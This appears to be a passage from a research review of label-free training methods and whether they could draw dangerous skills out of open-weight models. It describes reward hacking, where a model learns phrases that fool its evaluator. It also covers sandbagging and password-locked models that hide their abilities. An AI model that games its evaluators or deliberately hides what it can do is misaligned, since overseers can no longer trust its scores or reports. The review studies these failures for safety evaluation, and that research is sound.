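Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) theorize in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the useful signal was already in the pre-training data. They define coherence as the log-probability that the model gives to a whole set of answers when it predicts each one from those before it. ICM's measure is slightly different, since the model predicts each label from all the others. The model could describe coherent answers in few bits, because each answer makes the next less surprising. Searching for such answers uses regularities that the model learned in pre-training.

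The theory implies that these methods work best on subjects that pre-training covered well. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that rises as the model's predictions get closer to the real distribution of answers. The bound guarantees nothing on questions unrelated to the model's training. They caution that it describes the worst case and does not prove that coherence beats other approaches in practice. Still, the bound is consistent with the failure on poems about the sun, and it gives a reason to expect label-free methods to be better at eliciting latent capabilities than at teaching new ones.

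### Where true labels pull ahead

The most direct evidence comes from larger datasets. GSM8K and Alpaca both have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The simple label-free methods improved it less, and in most cases not at all. In some runs, accuracy fell to between 50 and 55 per cent, close to guessing.

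Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger training runs taught the model something new, while the label-free methods could only bring out what it had already learned. They did not test this explanation separately or run ICM itself on the larger sets. If they are right, label-free methods can replace a few thousand labels but not tens of thousands. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on a small set of expert labels may then have a fair idea of what someone could achieve without labels, but one who has used a large set may have achieved much more than that.

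### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM with the published code, with mixed results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell sharply to about 46 per cent before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65 per cent and gradually fell to 60. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

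ICM has worked for at least one other group. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to moral judgements with four open-weight base models. Its labels agreed with people's at least 81 per cent of the time on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on questions of commonsense morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant. The method therefore seems to work, but inconsistently, and results on one type of question are a poor guide to results on another.

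ICM is also slow, because to decide whether to accept a new label it has to recalculate the probability of every label it already has. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end Nvidia chips to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Alizadeh and colleagues used only about 2,000 of Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements because of the computation required.

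Wen and colleagues used a faster variant for Claude. It divides the examples into several groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one group, and uses that model to relabel the group left out. This avoids the quadratic growth in compute, though it requires several fine-tuning runs in each round. For a trainer with open weights, bootstrapping is probably more practical, because it is simple and loses little accuracy on these tests.

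The consistency rule for TruthfulQA, one of the original benchmarks, also leaked information about the true labels to ICM. Wen and colleagues required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were right or both were wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the largest European city that does not host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all wrong, so the rule forces the model to mark all of them True or all of them False. If the model correctly marks London False, it must also mark Saint Petersburg False, even if it could not have judged that answer on its own. This leak may have inflated the TruthfulQA scores of both ICM and bootstrapping with consistency. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca did not use the true labels, so the results on those tasks are more trustworthy.

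### Misleading, unbalanced and unanswerable data

Benchmarks such as GSM8K are unusually easy for label-free methods because they contain similar numbers of right and wrong answers, every question has an answer, and no other feature of the text stands out more than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets without these advantages and uses them to test bootstrapped prompts and several kinds of linear probe (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity). It does not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so its results show problems that label-free fine-tuning is likely to share, but not how severe they would be.

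The researchers first added misleading features to maths problems. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which was right half the time. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was presumably more salient to the model, so the methods were more likely to sort answers by whether they agreed with the professor.

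The same thing happened with real political statements. Although the prompt asked the model to judge whether each statement was factually correct, all but one type of method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. This could be a serious problem in a field where a widespread belief is wrong, because the model may have learned the popular answer better than the true one.

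To test methods on unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Scores were also low on balanced data, which a summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes to other salient features, such as the length of the text.

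Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. When all the maths solutions in the training set were wrong, two common kinds of label-free probe did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. The same probes did significantly worse when all the solutions were right.

Finally, they mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions, so nearly all the variation in its scores would come from the maths. If its scores were equally extreme for both, the maths would contribute about 50 per cent of the variation. For every label-free method, the figure was below 60 per cent, even though some scored the maths accurately. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

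Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and mixing label-free training with labels from easier tasks. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The failures are also hard to notice, because detecting them requires true labels, and anyone who had those would have little reason to use a label-free method.

### What the trainer still has to supply

A trainer who uses ICM or bootstrapping has to collect proposed answers as well as questions. For GSM8K, Wen and colleagues had language models write several solutions to each problem, which takes little compute if the model sometimes gets the problem right. The trainer also has to describe what to look for, such as the more helpful response, and the poem experiment shows the effect of leaving the important part out of that description.

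The consistency rules also take some thought. A program can tell that two maths solutions disagree by comparing the final numbers. It would struggle with two explanations of why a student's crystals came out cloudy, which may conflict, mean the same thing in different words, or both be partly right. Comparisons avoid this problem, because "explanation A is better than explanation B" contradicts its reverse whatever the subject. On Alpaca, this rule was enough to stop the labels from all becoming identical, which almost always happened without it. But the rule doesn't help the model decide which explanation is better.

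The hardest thing to know without labels is when to stop. In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a small Llama chat model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Across 100 repetitions, its average accuracy rose from 25 per cent to 36 per cent after 40 rounds. Had each run stopped at its best round, the average would have been 46 per cent. The best round came about halfway through, but finding it required the true answers. The collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw on Alpaca poses the same problem. They thought it unfair to report only the peak accuracy, because someone training without labels could not count on knowing when to stop.

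A trainer who can have an expert or a program check just 300 answers avoids most of the risk of ruining the model. A sample of that size measures accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, which is usually enough to notice a fall from 46 to 36 per cent.

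## Reinforcement learning without correct answers

ICM and bootstrapping teach a model to judge proposed answers. A trainer who wants the model to write better answers usually uses reinforcement learning, which normally needs a correct answer or a human judgement to score each attempt. Several methods replace that score with one that needs no labels. In models that are already fairly good at a task, these methods can work almost as well as training with correct answers. In weaker models they often fail, and some make a model much worse if training goes on too long.

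### How the training works

The methods use the usual reinforcement learning loop. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, often 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Most of the methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

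Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The correct answer affects training only through the rewards, so a trainer who doesn't have it can change the scoring rule and keep the rest of the loop.

The rule doesn't have to be right every time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of scoring errors. If a rule accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, at random, the learning signal shrinks to

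1 − a − b

of its full strength. A rule that errs 20 per cent of the time in both directions keeps 60 per cent of the signal. In one study they cite, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from about 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, although the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the training questions. Without any errors it reached 76 per cent. A Llama model was less robust and collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent.

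Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In another study from the survey, a model trained with a rule that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" had an accuracy of 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound rule. For label-free methods, whether the model can exploit scoring errors therefore matters more than how often they occur.

### Majority vote

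In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a question many times and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. *TTRL* (2025) used this method to train the model on each benchmark's questions, without their answers, and then tested it on the same questions. This approach would suit someone with a particular list of problems to solve.

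Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60 per cent of the time. The probability that at least three of five samples are correct is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 32 per cent. With 65 samples instead of five, the two figures are about 95 and 5 per cent. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers, even if it is wrong. Training compounds the effect by making the winning answer more common in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote grows from round to round, and proposes checking answers with a software tool before settling the vote.

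When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the vote. For example, voting works well if a model is right 30 per cent of the time and its mistakes are all different. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, which is a particular risk in complex reasoning according to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Taking more samples makes the result steadier but cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. As recently as November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that there was no formal account of when such votes are reliable, and that this was an obstacle to designing better methods.

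TTRL can nevertheless match training on correct answers. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that TTRL raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 58 to about 74 per cent on MATH-500, the same score as training on correct answers. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested TTRL on ten models and found that it worked consistently on the Qwen family but often brought no gain on others.

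Like ICM's rule for maths solutions, voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it does not suit open-ended explanations.

### The model's own certainty

A model's confidence can serve as a reward for any kind of text, because the model assigns a probability to every word it writes. Intuitor, a method that Roy and colleagues also tested, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from being equal across its vocabulary, averaged over the answer. A model that gives every word the same probability scores zero, and one that puts nearly all the probability on a single word scores highly.

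Other methods reward low entropy, a closely related measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

If two words each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. At 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.33. Entropy does not depend on which word is right, so a model that is confidently wrong gets a good score.

The results are uneven. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, Intuitor raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 72 per cent on MATH-500. On a programming benchmark, it raised the score from 4 to 12.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for training with correct answers. But on GSM8K, which has easier school problems, the same model's score fell from 81.5 to 78 per cent, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 73 to 27. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reducing entropy helped, but its own experiments indicate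 that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve a model.

### A second model's judgement

A second model may notice mistakes that the first one makes with confidence. In Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, the reward is the average log-probability that another model, the verifier, gives to the words of an answer:

r = (1/T) Σ log q(word t | the question and the earlier words)

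T is the number of words and q is the probability the verifier gives each word. If every word has a probability of 0.5, the reward is −0.69, and if every word has a probability of 0.05, the reward is −3.0. Answers that the verifier rates as more probable therefore get a higher reward. The method works on open-ended requests, which have no single final answer to vote on.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on a set of requests without using the human-style ratings that came with them. Two AI judges compared the models' answers from before and after training, and preferred the later answers 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of the time. One trained model won 44 per cent of comparisons with a version trained on preference ratings. They describe this as matching that version, though the model trained without ratings narrowly lost.

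Better verifiers produced higher win rates. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained, the win rate was 55.8 per cent with a verifier that had random weights, 63 per cent with the model as its own verifier, and 70 per cent with the best verifier from another family. Some of the improvement comes from the training process, but most comes from the verifier. The reward pulls the trained model towards answers that the verifier would give, so this method might also teach the model knowledge it lacks, rather than only elicit knowledge it has, but this would require a verifier that already has the missing knowledge.

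The reward can also come from an evaluator's judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME; Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), an evaluator reads each solution and answers the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log-probability of "Yes". When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from roughly 30 per cent to over 90, closely tracking that of a model trained with correct answers. Part of that rise may come from learning the required format, since the scoring program counted only answers that the model had put in a box.

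After much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion", which made the evaluator accept wrong solutions, a problem known as reward hacking. Averaging the outputs of four different evaluators did not prevent it, because the model found patterns that most of them accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answers to some of the questions did help. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers for 10 per cent of the questions and declined only slightly with 1 per cent. For a trainer, labelling 1 per cent of the questions is therefore much safer than labelling none, and it costs about a hundredth as much as labelling them all.

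### Random rewards

If the program scores each answer by tossing a coin, it accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones. The signal is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the model should learn nothing. But when Shao and colleagues used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewards based on a majority vote by 27.1 and rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1.

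The same training did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, and some got worse. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards based on correct answers had a much clearer advantage on a 2025 competition whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. The label-free rewards changed the score on that competition by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so if most of the randomly rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. Random rewards therefore can't work just because most of the rewarded answers are right. Shao and colleagues looked instead at how the model solved problems. Before training, 65 per cent of its solutions contained Python code, whose output the model predicted without running it. Solutions with code were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those without. Training with random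 rewards eventually raised the share with code to more than 90 per cent.

A prompt can produce much of the same effect. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every solution with a sentence proposing to use Python, its score rose 15 points to 64.4 per cent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim that reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that it beats the gains from prompting alone. Shao and colleagues now warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

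### Three explanations and their evidence

GRPO usually uses clipping, which limits how much one round of training can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a word at 50 per cent can rise to 60 per cent, but a word at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent. Shao and colleagues suggest that this favours habits the model already has, such as writing code. When they turned clipping off in three ways, accuracy did not improve over 650 training steps as it had with clipping, although some further runs without clipping improved by chance.

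Chen and colleagues calculated bounds on the effect and concluded that clipping gives no useful learning signal, though it does make the model more confident. Experiments by Mao and colleagues are also evidence that clipping doesn't fully explain the gains. In an early set of runs, no word's probability moved far enough to reach the clipping limit, yet 5 of the 30 models trained with random rewards gained more than 10 points. Clipping may still make gains more likely.

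**Contamination.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the MATH-500 test questions during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of them from their opening words, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated Shao and colleagues' experiment on Qwen and Llama models and again found gains only for Qwen. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced lasting gains but random ones did not. The paper also found that the official chat format greatly lowered the Qwen model's starting score, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced memorised answers to particular layers of the network.

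This is strong evidence about Qwen and MATH-500. It cannot account for every case, because Chen and colleagues report gains in Llama models, and Mao and colleagues found gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves.

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a better model. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and a coin toss decides whether each answer is rewarded. On average, half a wrong answer is rewarded if seven of the eight are right, compared with three and a half if only one is right. "Better" would have to mean better at the task in question, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other misleading rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. Chen and colleagues also report an objection from other researchers, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and attributed the published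 gains to quirks of the algorithm and the tests. Gupta and Joshi's survey, published in October 2026, still treats the question as open.

### The OLMo experiments

Mao and colleagues tested the strength explanation by following one model, OLMo-2, through its training. Its developer published many checkpoints, and the researchers trained each one for 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic, four times with rewards for correct answers and eight times with random rewards. The table lists a selection of these checkpoints, with their ages in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Mid-training is a later phase with more carefully chosen data.

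| Checkpoint | Score before (%) | Correct rewards: mean gain (points) | Correct rewards: best run (%) | Random rewards: mean gain (points) | Random rewards: best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 1.8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 27.6 | 55.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3,896 billion, end of pre-training | 2.5 | 79.5 | 90.5 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
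| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 77.5 |

The second and third rows are the two checkpoints with equal starting scores but very different best runs. Luck does not explain the difference, because their mean gains also differed, at 1.8 and 27.6 points. Random rewards left both at an average of 3 per cent, so a developer who had tried only random rewards could not have told which checkpoint was ready to learn arithmetic.

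Random rewards began to work only in mid-training, and not reliably. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at three checkpoints. Of the 96 runs, 15 ended at 50 per cent or more, but all 15 fell below that level when the marking program required the answer format specified in the prompt.

To separate the effects of data quality and model state, Mao and colleagues then had the last two checkpoints in the table write four answers each to every one of 500 questions. They decided the reward for each answer by coin toss and trained both checkpoints on each set 16 times, with identical answers and rewards.

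| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot by itself account for this difference, since the two checkpoints received the same number of wrongly rewarded answers. The training also used no clipping. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to capabilities that the later checkpoint had but did not fully use.

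The evidence that it improves more is weaker than the averages suggest. Only one of six preplanned statistical tests remained significant after correction, and that test measured the size of the changes in either direction. The scores also depended on how the program marked the answers. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the program could pick up a number from the invented one. When the researchers ignored everything after the first answer, this checkpoint started at 41.5 per cent instead of 2.5, and training lowered its score.

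The prompt's content also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. One run at a late mid-training checkpoint rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent, although the average run ended at 17.5 per cent, slightly below where it started. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23 per cent. The coin tosses had no information about arithmetic, but the instruction could bring out relevant behaviour for training to reinforce.

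Training with random rewards therefore produces a few good models and many poor ones, and the trainer needs labels to find a good one. As Mao and colleagues point out, choosing one of eight finished runs adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. But a single bit can distinguish an excellent model from a useless one. The trainer also needs labels to decide when to stop, because 35 of the 96 mid-training runs reached 50 per cent at some point and most of them later fell back below it.

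An attacker probably has the resources to do this. Twenty marked answers would usually be enough to tell a model that scores 80 per cent from one that scores 15, and the 64 runs with shared data took the equivalent of about 17 hours on a single high-end Nvidia chip. But someone with labels to spare would get better results by training on them. At the checkpoint where random rewards worked best, all four runs with correct rewards scored at least 98.5 per cent.

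### Weak models

Majority voting and self-certainty also depend on the starting model. Roy and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same way and got these scores on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Parameters | Before training | Correct answers | Majority vote (TTRL) | Self-certainty (Intuitor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
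| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

Early in training, the smallest model often produced no correct answer among its samples, so the vote chose a wrong one, and training reinforced it until the model could not solve any problems. Training with correct answers still helped this model, because when every attempt in a group is wrong, they all receive the same reward and the weights don't change.

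A model's starting score can understate its ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 3.8 per cent on MATH-500, far below the smallest model, and majority voting raised its score to 53.6 per cent. It already solved 55 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so it evidently had some mathematical ability that its starting score did not reflect.

Roy and colleagues partly remedied the problem by starting with easy questions, moving gradually to harder ones, and skipping any question on which no two samples agreed. The smallest model then reached 32.8 per cent on MATH-500, almost as high as when trained with correct answers, but its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, fell from 29 to 23 per cent. The method requires questions sorted by difficulty, which another language model can write.

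Such remedies are unlikely to help a model that lacks the skill altogether. OLMo's checkpoint at 34 billion tokens barely improved even with correct rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with correct answers makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but reduces the range of problems it can solve in many tries. If a base model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Training can make that rare success common, which is elicitation, and a model can learn even less from a label-free reward than from a correct answer.

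Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger open-weight models are more likely to give the right answer often enough for it to win a vote, so the failures of a half-billion-parameter model should not reassure a developer about to release a much stronger one.

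## Whether these methods unlock dangerous skills

Label-free fine-tuning probably adds little to the risk of cyberattacks, because a program can already check many hacking attempts at almost no cost. It could matter more in biology, where expert labels are scarce, but a model's own judgements are also least trustworthy there. Most of this is inference, because nearly all experiments with label-free methods have used maths, code or the classification of ordinary text. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that trained a model without labels and then measured a dangerous capability.

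In a related study, *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful requests into the maths questions for majority-vote training and recorded how often five small chat models complied. Training usually strengthened whatever a model already did. One Qwen model's compliance fell from 36 to 2 per cent on one set of requests and rose from 82 to 94 per cent on another. The study measured willingness to answer, so it doesn't show whether voting can improve the answers.

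### Where the training signal would come from

In computer security, success is often obvious. Hacking competitions hide a short piece of text, called a flag, inside a practice system, and contestants solve the challenge by submitting that text. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that many real tasks have an equally clear result, such as access to previously inaccessible data. A trainer can let a model attempt many challenges, keep the attempts that succeed and fine-tune the model on them.

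Strictly speaking, the program's verdict is a label, since it comes from outside the model, but it costs almost nothing and is nearly always right. Majority voting or self-certainty would replace it with a signal that is no cheaper and much less reliable. The trainer has to pay for the challenges, the practice systems and the computing, and label-free methods reduce none of these costs.

Attacks on live systems are harder to practise. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. A trainer would therefore have to build a realistic copy of the target, which again requires effort but no labels.

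Biology has no single equivalent of the flag. Majority voting suits written questions with fixed options, but it still fails when the model's usual answer is wrong. That seems likely in laboratory work, where much of the knowledge is tacit, learned by practice and seldom written down. A model trained on published text may settle on a textbook answer that doesn't work in the lab.

A second model could judge open-ended advice, but it may miss important mistakes. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted errors in chemistry answers in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. The better of two AI-based grading methods marked down only 51 per cent of them, and the other marked down 10.5 per cent. A model trained on such grades could learn to write convincing procedures that don't work.

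The only conclusive way to test a laboratory procedure is to carry it out, which can take days. To check every answer this way, reinforcement learning with eight attempts at each of 500 questions would require 4,000 experiments. The table compares the fields.

| Kind of task | What can check an attempt | What free labels would save |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a practice system | A program | Almost nothing |
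| Attacking a live system | The result of the attack, though the attacker may get only one try | Little |
| Biology questions with fixed options | An expert's answer key | Possibly a lot, if the model's usual answer is right |
| Open-ended laboratory advice | An expert or an experiment | A lot in principle, but the model's own labels are unreliable |
| Hands-on laboratory work | An experiment | Very little, because the person still has to practise |

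### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

No one has a list of the latent capabilities in an ordinary model, so it is hard to measure how much training is needed to bring them out. Researchers have avoided this problem by hiding a skill they know the model has and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only one letter and gives the model very little to learn from.

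The quality of the examples mattered. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their own hidden ability, however many examples they received. Training locked models on answers from the model they had been taught to imitate slightly improved their performance on two of the four tasks. This is surprising because those answers showed the poor performance that the training was meant to remove.

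Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining faults in code, if the locked model still sometimes succeeded. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden skills from models. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues also built a model that resisted prompting on coding tasks, but fine-tuning still recovered its coding skill.

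In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid skills in versions of a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and another team tried to find out which versions were underperforming. Training on one example was again enough: a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model. Neither training on other tests nor training the models to stop refusing did so. Claude Opus 4.1 supplied the correct answers, so the second team didn't need a human expert to write them, but it did need to know which skill to look for.

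Later researchers have made hidden skills harder to recover. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a model that could find 71 per cent of a set of difficult software flaws. A password-locked version reported fewer than 1 per cent of them. After a very small amount of training on a weaker model's answers, it reported 61 per cent, although the weaker model could find only about 8 per cent. This is the best evidence that training on poor, unlabelled answers can recover a much stronger skill. A version hardened against retraining reported only 8 per cent after the same training, but the hardening failed soon after the researchers continued training.

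Reinforcement learning has also failed outright on models that Jang and colleagues trained to hold back on biosecurity and AI research tasks, although fine-tuning on example answers quickly recovered the suppressed skills. If a model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward, even with a perfect check. Majority voting would presumably do worse, as it did with the smallest Qwen model.

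### Why natural skills may be harder to bring out

A password-locked model may only have to learn a simple rule, such as "answer badly unless the password is present". A little training can remove that rule without improving the underlying skill. In an ordinary model, the skill may be weak, scattered across parts of the network, or tied to contexts no one has thought to try.

Greenblatt and colleagues describe two further differences. Their models had been specially trained in the hidden skill, which may have made it unusually prominent and so easier to recover. The locked models also still imitated attempts at the task, which gave reinforcement learning some partial successes to build on, whereas an ordinary model might make no useful attempt. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results.

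How a skill is hidden affects how much data it takes to unlock. In a small experiment with artificial functions, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that had learned the password rule from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it later through fine-tuning. Even the larger amount was small, and every model was eventually unlocked.

For natural skills, the best evidence comes from the arithmetic experiments that Mao and colleagues ran on OLMo's checkpoints. No comparable results seem to exist for dangerous skills, so it is unclear how readily a current open-weight model would respond to training in a subject such as virology. Its response could also differ between parts of the same subject.

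A model that scores low on a test may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not show it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes to distinguish these cases by measuring how much information about the task training adds to the weights. A large improvement from very little information would suggest that the model already had the skill.

Developers can look for such improvements by changing the weights as well as the prompts, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) recommends. If ten examples sharply raise a model's score, the skill is easy to elicit, but if they don't, the model may lack the skill or the examples may have been poorly chosen.

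### Copying a stronger model

A trainer can also use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. No person has to write or mark the answers, so distillation removes much of the same cost as the methods that rely on a model's own judgements. Unlike those methods, it can also bring in knowledge from outside the model being trained.

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training an open model on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40 per cent of the performance gap between them in one chemistry test. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from new knowledge rather than better use of knowledge the open model already had. That distinction may matter less than the size of the gain to a developer deciding whether to release a model. A test that uses only the model's own labels would miss any gains an attacker could get by training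 the model on a stronger model's outputs, and stronger models keep appearing after the release.

Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, does not have to come from a stronger model. Its value depends on whether the trainer can remove the bad examples. In computer security, a program can discard failed attempts, so a model can produce its own exercises and learn from its successes. For laboratory advice, the trainer would have to find an expert to read the examples or accept an unknown number of errors. The scarcity of experts therefore limits synthetic data much as it limits ordinary labels.

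### Gains that need no training

Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that people could greatly improve AI models without expensive retraining, for example by giving them tools or better prompts. Much of this is now done with scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, run commands, see the results and try again. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including using more computing power to produce each answer.

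Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They considered five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps in each attempt, better prompts, a better workflow, and fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions. Only the last changes the weights. With just eight hours of computing on a high-end Nvidia chip, they raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting level. The challenges came from a competition for high-school students, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended targets. But the researchers allowed no help from outside sources or stronger models, and a real attacker would have both.

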